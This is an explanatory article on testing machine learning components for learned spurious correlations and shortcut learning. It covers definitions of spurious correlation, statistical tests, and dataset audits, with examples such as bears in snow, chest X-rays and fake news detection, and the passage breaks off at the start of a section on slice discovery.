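# Testing machine learning components for learned spurious correlations

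## What is a learned spurious correlation, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A machine learning component is a part of a larger system that learned its behaviour from data, such as the object detector that finds pedestrians in a vehicle's camera images. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example has a label, which is the answer the component should give for that input.

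A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for images, contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes these numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) warns that even zero loss on the training data guarantees nothing about performance on new images. Statistical guarantees exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

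Developers therefore set aside part of the collected data before training, then run the finished component on it and count the correct answers. This held-out test catches a component that has merely memorised its training examples. As *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains, the test assumes that its examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning roughly the same sources in the same mix. An accidental pattern in the collected data will therefore usually appear in both parts.

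A cue is a feature of the input that accompanies the label in the data but should not decide the answer. The correlation between cue and label is spurious if it holds in the collected data but cannot be relied on when the component is in use. A component has learned a shortcut if its decision rule depends on such a correlation.

### Two components with the same score

An invented test set has 1,000 photographs, half of bears and half of dogs. Snow is in the background of 95% of the bear photographs and 5% of the dog photographs. One component has learned to answer "bear" whenever there is snow and "dog" otherwise. Another recognises the animal's shape and misclassifies 5% of images, whatever the background. The table splits the images into groups, each made up of all the test cases with the same combination of label and cue.

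| Group | Images | Snow rule, correct | Shape component, correct on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear with snow | 475 | 475 | 451.25 |
| Bear without snow | 25 | 0 | 23.75 |
| Dog with snow | 25 | 0 | 23.75 |
| Dog without snow | 475 | 475 | 451.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both components score 95%. The snow rule fails on all 50 images where snow and animal disagree, and a developer who looks only at the total has no way of knowing it. A larger test of the same kind would not help, since with 100,000 images both would get about 95,000 right. The difference appears when the conditions change. In summer, with no snow anywhere, the snow rule calls every animal a dog and misses every bear, while the shape component still gets 95% right. (Reporting the accuracy of the worst group, 0% against 95%, would have separated the two before summer came.)

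A component that uses the shortcut can even score higher on the held-out test than one that doesn't. Suppose that the shape component's 50 errors all come from 100 blurred images, on which it does no better than chance, and that snow accompanies the animals in those images as often as elsewhere. A third component that uses shape on the clear images and snow on the blurred ones gets 95 of the blurred ones right, raising overall accuracy to 99.5%. A developer choosing by score would pick it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this point. For linear regression, a simple kind of model, it proves a trade-off between the strength of the learned spurious correlation and the test loss. Relying on the cue can improve performance as long as the data keep coming from the same distribution.

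Ordinary training does not discourage a model from relying on spurious cues, because the loss depends on the outputs and the labels, and nobody tells the algorithm which features are cues. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that training tends to favour a cue when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended feature. They trace the correlations to how people assemble data sets: too few examples to rule out the simpler hypothesis, some groups much larger than others, or sampling noise. Bell and Wang add that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

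Psychologists met the same problem with Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans gave 50 correct answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that questioners unconsciously tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. In more exhibitions of the usual kind, Hans would have kept answering correctly, because the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view.

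Bell and Wang describe a medical example of this pattern in a neural network, from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of the trained model's activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals placed it slightly differently, so its position was a clue to where the X-ray was taken, and therefore to how common pneumonia was there.

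### What the National Academies committee found

The example of bears and dogs comes from the National Academies committee, which mentions a system that relied on snow as critical evidence for bears. The committee gives no source, and the case closely resembles a well-known experiment with huskies and wolves, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. The committee studied safety-critical systems, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, such as automated vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid. The National Academies summary excludes chatbots and describes the work as a snapshot of knowledge at the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the work through a contract.

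According to Finding 3-6 of the National Academies report, developers need to test machine learning components to ensure that they have not learned spurious correlations, which requires advances in test data design and explanation capabilities. The committee proposes two checks. The first requires an explanation capability that lets engineers see which input variables or image regions were responsible for a prediction. In the bear example, an engineer would hope to see the bear highlighted rather than the snow. The second is the mutation test, in which a tester alters a supposedly irrelevant part of the input, such as the background, and checks whether the output changes. The committee notes that developers can make similar alterations to the training data to break an accidental correlation before a component learns it.

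Engineers can prove properties of some conventional software, but the committee says that verification of machine learning components "is forced to rely on testing". Its first reason is that these components lack the written functional specification that a conventional component has. For a component that must find cars in images, it is not clear how anyone would specify what it means for a car to be there. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and they are always incomplete. If nearly every bear in the examples has snow behind it, the examples specify a rule based on snow about as well as they specify the intended rule.

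Formal proofs do little to solve this problem. They can guarantee that a network's answer will stay the same under any change to the pixels below a chosen size, but the National Academies committee calls the types of change they cover highly restrictive and notes that the methods do not scale to large networks. The committee adds in its research agenda that simple image perturbations often cannot describe real changes, such as a change in the weather. Swapping snow for grass greatly changes a large part of the picture, so a proof about small changes would not cover it even if the network were small enough to verify. Inspecting the network's internals does not solve the problem either, because engineers have difficulty determining how a network defines the features it extracts, according to the National Academies introduction to the technology.

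Two gaps in the research agenda follow from this. Research Gap 4 is the need for practical methods to prevent, or at least detect, the learning of non-causal relationships. If developers can anticipate a spurious correlation, they can engineer the training data to disrupt it, but the National Academies committee sets the higher goal of guaranteeing that every statistical relationship learned by a safety-critical system has a causal basis. Existing methods for learning causally sound representations often need data from controlled interventions, which may be hard to obtain in these applications. Research Gap 5 is the need for scalable methods of explanation and attribution. Attribution here includes tracing a decision back to influential training examples. The committee compares both kinds of explanation to debuggers for data and concedes that, like debuggers, they take a lot of human labour.

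### The dispute over what counts as spurious

Research Gap 4 equates "spurious" with "non-causal", which is the standard meaning in statistics. On a popular view of causation, the link between two variables is causal if intervening on one changes the other. A link that arises by chance, or because some third variable drives both, is spurious. Machine learning researchers often mean something else. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers, of which 49 came from a random sample of search results and 16 were frequently cited works, and found four other criteria in use:

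- *Relevance*: a component should use only correlations that are relevant to the task.
- *Generalisability*: it should use only correlations that carry over to unseen data.
- *Human-likeness*: it should use only correlations that a person would use for the same task.
- *Harmfulness*: it should not use correlations that are socially or ethically harmful.

These do not cover the same correlations. Tidal range and the brightness of the night correlate because the phase of the moon affects both, so the link is non-causal. It is also stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model predicting tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. In abusive text detection, mentions of minority groups correlate with abuse because those groups receive so much of it. This correlation is stable too, but a component that exploits it will penalise innocent mentions of those groups.

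Formal definitions have not settled the matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature in the field, and then proposes its own. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a compact version of the generalisability criterion. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares the training distribution with the distribution in deployment, with $y$ as the correct answer:

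$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

Under this definition, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but no such information in deployment. The definition does not involve causation. It also requires that information to disappear completely. If snow appeared behind 60% of bears and 40% of dogs in deployment, it would still carry a little information and could fall outside the definition, even though the snow rule's accuracy would have dropped from 95% to 60%.

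The criteria can give very different results for the same cue, as bird identification shows. Bell and Wang observe that Waterbirds, a data set for testing susceptibility to spurious correlations, rests on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to telling water birds from land birds. But All About Birds' *Building Skills the 4 Keys to Bird Identification*, a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists habitat as one of four keys to identification, along with size and shape, colour pattern and behaviour. The presenters of All About Birds' *Inside Birding* say that experts who use the four keys identify more birds.

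Habitat is therefore a legitimate clue under the human-likeness criterion. Its relevance depends on whether the task is to classify the bird's own pixels or to name a bird in the field. It generalises to wild birds where they normally live, but not to a duck in a car park. The harm from a mistake depends on how someone uses the answer, and is very small in a hobbyist's phone app. The causal criterion looks like the strictest of the five, but it also gives a mixed result. Pasting a lake behind a sparrow does not turn it into a duck, so the link is non-causal by the test of intervention. Yet ducks are on lakes because they are ducks, which is a causal basis of a sort, running from the label to the background. The committee did not specify in its stated goal which reading it intends.

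A cue can be useful for some inputs and irrelevant or misleading for others. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, give examples in which the background is critical for recognition, helpful, uninformative or misleading. In one misleading case, snow in the background might lead a component to classify a cheetah in South Africa as a snow leopard. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) makes the same argument about driving. A component must use the speed of cars in the neighbouring lane when they are braking for a pedestrian whom the driver cannot see, but ignore it when they are only queuing for an exit.

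Human performance is a poor standard for judging whether a model's use of background is a fault, because a component that seems human-like could still fail on the cheetah. In the experiments of *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), people recognised small objects better in a fitting scene than with minimal context, and worse in a scene that did not fit than with minimal context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 current image models and found that removing the natural background reduced accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Given only the background, six representative models still ranked the right class first for 13.3% of images on average. This is good evidence that the models use background, but whether it is evidence of a fault depends on the criterion.

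The choice of definition matters to testers because somebody must declare part of the input irrelevant before a mutation test can alter it. Generalisability is probably the most workable criterion for safety engineering, although Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify the conditions to which a correlation should generalise, and that every correlation would be spurious if it had to generalise to all possible conditions. Safety engineers already have to specify an operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, so they can judge a correlation by whether it holds across that range. By this criterion, habitat is a sound clue for a component that counts wild birds on a lake, but a spurious one for a component that must recognise the same species in crates at a customs post.

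## What would count as showing that a component does not rely on one?

Tests can support the claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a component's reliance on a named cue is below a stated bound within a stated operational domain. For the bear detector, the claim might be that in daylight photographs from this park's cameras, replacing the snow with grass changes the answer in fewer than 0.1% of cases. No amount of testing can support the stronger claim that a component has learned no spurious correlation at all, because that claim covers every cue in the data, including the ones nobody has thought of, and every input the component could receive.

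### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ordinary training produces models that differ in the same way as the invented snow rule and shape component. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on a held-out test. The model a developer gets can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values.

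D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A model with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ fits them exactly as well as one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, since both give 0.3, but the two models predict different courses for the rest of the epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

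They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

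The experiment closest to shortcut learning used BERT, a language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and compared the results for each profession with the share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so some had picked up the gender cue much more than others.

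The medical evidence is more limited. Ten models for reading retinal scans differed more from one another on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, but the stress test on that camera type had only 287 images. Among ten models for skin conditions, the variation looked systematic for one of the four skin types examined, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

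Because the seed can matter this much, a test result belongs to the particular trained component that the tester ran. If the developer retrains it, even on the same data with the same settings, the tester has to start again. The variation is also useful, though. Unless the shortcut raises the held-out score, as it did with the blurred photographs, the developer can train several copies and keep the one that relies least on the cue, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not cost any held-out accuracy. (The chosen copy then needs a test on fresh data, since the luckiest of 50 copies will look better than it is.)

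### What a finite test leaves open

D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a contract, meaning an explicit statement of expected behaviour that the test could prove false. The weaker claim about the bear detector is a contract in this sense. Passing the test doesn't prove the contract for inputs unlike those tested, because for any finite set of test images, a component could give the right answer on all of them and follow the snow rule everywhere else.

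A less contrived example would be a detector that uses the animal's shape by day and the brightness of the ground at night, when it can't make out the shape. It would pass a daytime test of any size. Adding night images would reveal its reliance on brightness, but wouldn't show how it behaves in fog.

A theoretical result in the same work suggests that testers cannot assume a new model has the same weak spots as an earlier one. In a simplified neural network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift of the inputs could roughly triple the error of one trained network while barely affecting another with the same held-out error. The harmful shift depended on the random choices made in training the first network. They constructed the shift to do damage, so the result does not estimate how often such shifts occur in use.

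A tester who draws test inputs at random from the operational domain can use statistics to generalize from the sample to the average over that domain, but not to other domains, so the claim has to name the domain. The average can also hide serious failures. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%, because the usual score weights all cases and errors equally.

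### Defining reliance on a cue

The weaker claim also needs a definition of "reliance". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply one for the case of no reliance at all. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label, $Z$ for the cue and $f(X)$ for the component's output. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen if the cue had taken the value $z$ and all else had been left alone. The component is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

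$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z',$$

with exceptions allowed only on a set of cases that has probability zero. Anything the cue itself affects changes along with it. If there had been no snow, for example, there would be no glare from the snow on the bear's fur.

Nobody can observe both sides of this equation, because each photograph was taken either with snow or without. A tester can edit the photograph to approximate the missing one, which gives a matched pair. The alternative is to look in ordinary data for patterns that any invariant component must produce. Veitch and colleagues proved that these patterns depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. With $\perp$ for "is statistically independent of", the two main conditions are:

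$$\text{label causes input:} \quad f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

$$\text{input causes label:} \quad f(X) \perp Z$$

Recognising animals is a case of the first kind, since the bear causes the pixels. To meet the condition, the component's outputs must have the same distribution with and without snow among bears, and likewise among dogs. In the invented test set, the shape component is expected to recognise 95% of bears in both settings, so it satisfies the condition. The snow rule recognises all bears with snow and none without. The component that used snow only on blurred images would recognise 100% of bears with snow and about 90% without, so neither of these two satisfies the condition.

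Applying the second condition here would be a mistake because it would count a perfect detector as relying on snow. Such a detector would answer "bear" on 95% of the snow images and 5% of the others, since those are the percentages that contain bears.

For the second kind, Veitch and colleagues use a model that predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the input causes the label. The cue is the reviewer's cheerfulness. Suppose book buyers write more cheerful reviews than other customers and also click "helpful" more readily. Cheerfulness and votes then correlate through a common cause, and an invariant model's outputs should have the same distribution for cheerful and gloomy reviews.

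Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would make a model that uses only writing quality appear to rely on cheerfulness. A badly written review with many votes probably got them from generous book buyers, so it is probably cheerful. Among reviews with many votes, bad writing is therefore correlated with cheerfulness, even if the two are unrelated overall.

The second condition assumes that the cue and the label are correlated because they share a common cause. If they are correlated because of how people selected the data, the first condition applies even when the input causes the label, provided that the correlation is purely spurious. A correlation is purely spurious when the part of the text affected by the cue adds no information about the label once the cue and the rest of the text are known. A tester therefore has to know a fair amount about where the data came from before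 choosing which condition to check.

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Suppose that half of the bears are pale and half are dark, both in snow and on grass. A component gets all the dogs right but misses every pale bear in snow and every dark bear on grass. It recognises 50% of bears in both settings, so it satisfies the first condition perfectly, yet changing the background would change its answer for every bear. This can happen because the condition compares distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns individual inputs. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that no set of independence conditions implies any bound on how often the output stays the same when the cue changes. Veitch and colleagues add that the data may lack some values of the cue. Photographs with a light dusting of snow, for example,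 don't show how a component would respond to deep snow.

In practice the conditions seem more informative than this suggests. Veitch and colleagues trained versions of BERT on clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial cue, and penalised the models for violating one condition or the other. The label causes the input in this data, and the model trained with the penalty matching that structure changed its answer in 1.4% of cases when the researchers switched the cue in test reviews. The best model trained with the wrong penalty changed its answer in 2.8% of cases, and strong versions of that penalty damaged accuracy. In a second experiment, on real differences of sentiment, the wrong penalty made the models more sensitive to the cue than models with no penalty. The researchers knew this only because they had also edited the reviews and counted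 the changed answers.

### Testing the condition

Checking the first condition on a finite sample takes a statistical test. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposed the partial confounder test for this purpose, "confounder" being his word for the cue. It needs only the labels, the cue values and the component's outputs, and works as follows:

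1. Estimate how the cue depends on the label, for example how often snow appears with bears and with dogs.
2. Shuffle the cue values many times in a way that respects this dependence. In the bear example this is close to shuffling the snow tags among the bears and, separately, among the dogs.
3. Measure how strongly the outputs correlate with the real cue values and with each shuffled set.
4. Report the share of shuffled sets that match the outputs more closely than the real values do. This is the p-value.

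A small p-value means that the outputs follow the cue more closely than the label can explain. No such test can work for every possible distribution of the data. Spisak's version makes assumptions about how the cue depends on the label but none about the component's outputs. This is sensible because a neural network's outputs are harder to describe than the cue or the label.

An earlier version of the work, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), applied the test to models that predict intelligence scores from brain scans. The test detected reliance on the subject's age and on when in the study the scan took place. It also showed that, in a model for diagnosing autism, an attempt to remove the effect of head movement had left the predictions more dependent on movement than before, in the opposite direction. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues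 implies that the conditional test may be the wrong one for the intelligence models if brain connectivity influences intelligence rather than the other way round.

After two standard corrections to the intelligence model, the p-values for age and scan date rose to between 0.16 and 0.73. Spisak concluded that any remaining bias was most probably negligible, because with 999 subjects the test had high power, meaning a high probability of detecting an effect of a given size. In 94 to 100% of his simulation runs with 1,000 cases, the test detected a cue that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. If the brain data resemble the simulations, it is reasonable to believe that the remaining reliance was below about 4% of the variance. Whether 4% is negligible depends on what the predictions are for.

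The same p-values would have meant very little with a small sample. With 50 cases, the simulated test missed a cue of the same strength in 56 to 93% of runs, depending on the settings. If a developer treats "no significant difference" as a pass, a component is more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

An equivalence test removes this incentive. The tester first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. In the simplest version, the component passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A component whose true difference is equal to the margin then has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The table applies this test to invented results for bears with and without snow, using a margin of 2 percentage points.

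| Bears in each group | Accuracy with snow | Accuracy without snow | Significant difference at 5%? | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 2 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95.0% | 90.0% | No | −1.1 to 11.1 points | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 95.0% | 94.6% | No | −0.1 to 0.9 points | Yes |
| 100,000 | 95.0% | 94.6% | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 points | Yes |

The small test in the first row shows no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a drop of 11 points. In the last row, the difference is real but within the margin that the tester set for differences too small to matter. The tester should base this margin on an analysis of what a given loss of accuracy could do in use, and has to fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could always find a margin that the component meets.

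### How many matched pairs?

A test of equivalence between groups compares averages, so the component that confuses pale and dark bears would pass it. A matched-pair test would detect that component. The tester changes the background behind the same bear and measures the flip rate, which is the fraction of pairs in which the answer changes.

Suppose that a tester runs $n$ independent pairs and sees no flips. If the true flip rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

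$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 pairs and no flips, the bound is 0.1%. A single flip would raise it to about 0.16%. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Matched pairs require a similar check that the edit removed the cue. If some of the snow is still visible, the absence of flips is weak evidence that the component does not rely on it.

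Safety engineers often want much lower rates. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% performance, while safety-critical systems call for errors of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. To bound a flip rate at one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion independent pairs without a flip. Running them would take about 35 days at 1,000 pairs a second, but getting them would be harder, because a million edits of each of 3,000 photographs would not be independent. Pappas's figure applies to whole systems, which can have backups and safeguards, so a component may not have to meet it alone.

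The bound also applies only to the average flip rate over the domain. If one pair in 1,000 shows a night scene, a component that flips on every night scene and nowhere else has an overall flip rate of 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 pairs would contain about three night scenes, and observing no flips in three pairs gives an upper bound of 63% on the flip rate for night scenes. A tester who cares about night driving needs to collect thousands of night pairs and state a separate bound for them.

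### Should the goal be a causal guarantee?

The National Academies committee's goal, a causal basis for every learned relationship, is much more demanding than bounds on named cues. To guarantee it, a developer would need a complete list of what the network has learned and a causal model of the operational domain to check the list against. Nobody can currently extract such a list from a large network. For text, where the relevant variables include topic, tone and quality of writing, Veitch and colleagues judged that listing them all would be "a herculean task". Their theory avoids the task by considering one chosen cue at a time, which is also how bounds on named cues work.

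The committee's goal would also need a definition of "causal basis", and the definitions in use differ. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (2024) describes two ways of choosing a medical model's inputs on causal grounds. One keeps only the causes of the outcome. No image classifier could meet that standard, because pixels are consequences of the bear. The other can keep the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting it. This set includes the outcome's causes, its consequences, and the other causes of those consequences. Snow therefore qualifies as an input, because bear and snow together produce the picture, and knowing that there is snow helps to interpret a pale outline.

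A causal basis would not guarantee safety even if everyone agreed on what it meant. Veitch and colleagues note that the effect of an input on the label can differ between domains when the input interacts with a hidden common cause. Complete invariance is also not always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore this extra detail, although using it would improve the model's predictions in every domain. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a spurious correlation more narrowly, as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. A tester can check for such changes across an operational domain without a complete causal model.

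The weaker goal offers no protection against a cue that nobody named. Before the heatmaps drew attention to the metal token in the chest X-rays, a developer could have put tight, correct bounds on a model's reliance on the patient's age and sex even if the model relied on the token. This is a good reason for researchers to keep pursuing the committee's goal, but that goal is unusable as a condition for accepting a component today because no developer could show that a component meets it. Developers can bound reliance on named cues, though the usefulness of those bounds depends on how good the list of cues is.

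## How do testers find out which correlations to look for?

Mutation tests, matched pairs and tests of conditional independence all require someone to name a cue first. For example, a tester cannot swap snow for grass, or compare images of bears with and without snow, until somebody has suggested that snow might matter.

Testers can look for candidate correlations in the data before training anything, or in a trained component's mistakes. A cue is available if it accompanies the label in the data and a model could detect it from the input. A component uses a cue if changing the cue would change some of the component's answers. Searching the data can reveal available cues but not whether a particular component uses them. In the invented photographs, snow is available to both the snow rule and the shape component, since both receive the same images, but only the snow rule uses it.

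### Asking how the data came about

Testers can find candidates most easily by asking someone who knows how the team collected the data. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), a checklist for developers of machine learning systems, begins with the question "How did you select, collect or curate your dataset?" In one of its examples, from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers needed chest scans of people without the disease to compare with those of Covid-19 patients. Many used a common data set without realising that the patients in it were children. Their models appeared to detect Covid-19 but were distinguishing adults from children. Anyone who had asked where the comparison scans came from could have identified age as a cue before training began.

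For the bear detector, a tester would ask who took the photographs, where, in what season and with which camera, and whether any of the answers differ between the bear and dog photographs. This works for conditions that somebody remembers and thinks worth mentioning, but less well for surprises. Seedat and colleagues also mention football-tracking software that mistook a linesman's head for the ball, which would be hard to predict from any description of how the footage was made. They describe this kind of checking as largely manual at present and don't claim that their questions are exhaustive.

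### Ranking the recorded attributes

Many data sets come with metadata, such as the date of each image or the age of each patient, and software can check every recorded attribute instead of the few an expert thinks of. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a procedure called G-AUDIT that gives each attribute two scores.

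Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. With $A$ for the attribute and $Y$ for the label, it is the mutual information

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT rescales the result so that an attribute that determines the label scores 1. Snow in the invented photographs would score about 0.71.

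Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. A component usually receives only the image, so an attribute that predicts the label but can't be recovered from the image poses little danger. To measure detectability, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute and tests it on held-out data. But a model trained to predict snow could recognise the bear and guess from that. When the label causes the input, as it does with bears, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one snow detector on bears alone and another on dogs alone. They don't split the data when the input causes the label, because looking within one label can then create a correlation that doesn't otherwise exist, as it did with the badly written but popular book reviews.

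They applied the procedure to 25,331 images of skin lesions, which a component has to classify as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

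The highest-ranking attributes describe how the images were taken rather than the patient. An image's original size was easy to detect even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, probably because the original size correlates with the camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in the image.

An attribute with a utility of 0.05 predicts the label only weakly. In an evenly balanced yes/no problem, a yes/no cue with that score agrees with the label about 63% of the time. To find out how much such a weak cue could affect a model, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images, adjusted how well it predicted the label, and trained models on the result. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the area under the curve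 (AUC) fell by about 0.2. That is a large drop, since AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and chance is 0.5. This is a worst case, because a real cue may be harder to detect than the mark and is unlikely to reverse completely. The experiment also doesn't show that any model used the year of collection.

The scores from the other two audits need a lot of interpretation. One audit covered 5,201 excerpts from clinical notes, in which models had to identify stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Testers still cannot safely ignore race and sex, because all the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied only on specialty could therefore still perform differently for female or Black patients.

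The third data set held 34,386 intensive care records for predicting whether a patient would die. A missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator were among the most detectable attributes. A missing reading may reflect the habits of the staff, whereas a ventilator is a reasonable sign of severe illness. G-AUDIT cannot tell a shortcut from a sound clue, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to experts in the field. Better evidence that the scores identify real risks comes from *Data AUDIT* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method. It used results from hundreds of trained models and reports that the screening reliably found nearly imperceptible artifacts that cause bias.

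An audit can only rank attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues claim that their audit would automatically detect shortcuts that researchers had found by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays and chest drains in patients with collapsed lungs. That is true only if the metadata record them. A related attribute may help. If the records for the chest X-rays included the hospital, an audit could have flagged it and prompted someone to look for visible differences between hospitals, although a person would still have had to find the metal token. An audit also assigns zero utility to a condition that never varies. If every photograph was taken in daylight, daylight cannot help predict the label, but the component may still fail at night.

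### Training on a fragment of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of the input, chosen so that it should not be enough for the task. If the model succeeds anyway, the data contain an easier way to predict the label. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, cites earlier findings that models shown only the hypothesis do substantially better than chance.

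Verma applied the same idea to a popular collection of 21,417 real news articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published models routinely achieve an F1 score above 0.98 on it. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of articles labeled fake by the model that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model labels fake. A simple model that saw only the subject field scored 1.000, because real articles carry one of two subject tags and fake articles carry one of six others.

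Few developers would feed the subject tag to a detector, so Verma removed it and looked for other leaks. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training data. When Verma also removed the agency's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. A detector given only the headline still reached 0.9265.

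The real and fake articles still differed in house style. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays indicated real articles, while "video" and "featured image" indicated fake ones. Verma deleted the 1,000 most influential words from the vocabulary and the model still scored 0.926. It also reached 0.933 after training on only 543 articles, which would be surprising if the task required checking facts. The Reuters tag was one of hundreds of interchangeable signs of the publisher, so a tester who suspected only the tag, removed it and saw almost no change could have wrongly concluded that the detector was sound.

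For the bear detector, the equivalent would be to cover each animal with a plain rectangle of fixed size and train a model on the rest of the image. In the invented data, this model could reach 95% by using snow as a cue. A high score does not show which background cue is responsible. It also does not prove that the cue is spurious, since a headline, for example, might legitimately reveal that a story is absurd.

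A low score doesn't show that the data is free of spurious correlations either. Suppose that every fake article repeats its headline as its opening sentence and that fake and real articles are otherwise alike. A model given only the headlines or only the text below them would do no better than chance, but a model given both could learn to detect the repetition.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery starts from a trained component and searches its errors for groups that nobody has labelled. A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, such as bears without snow. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

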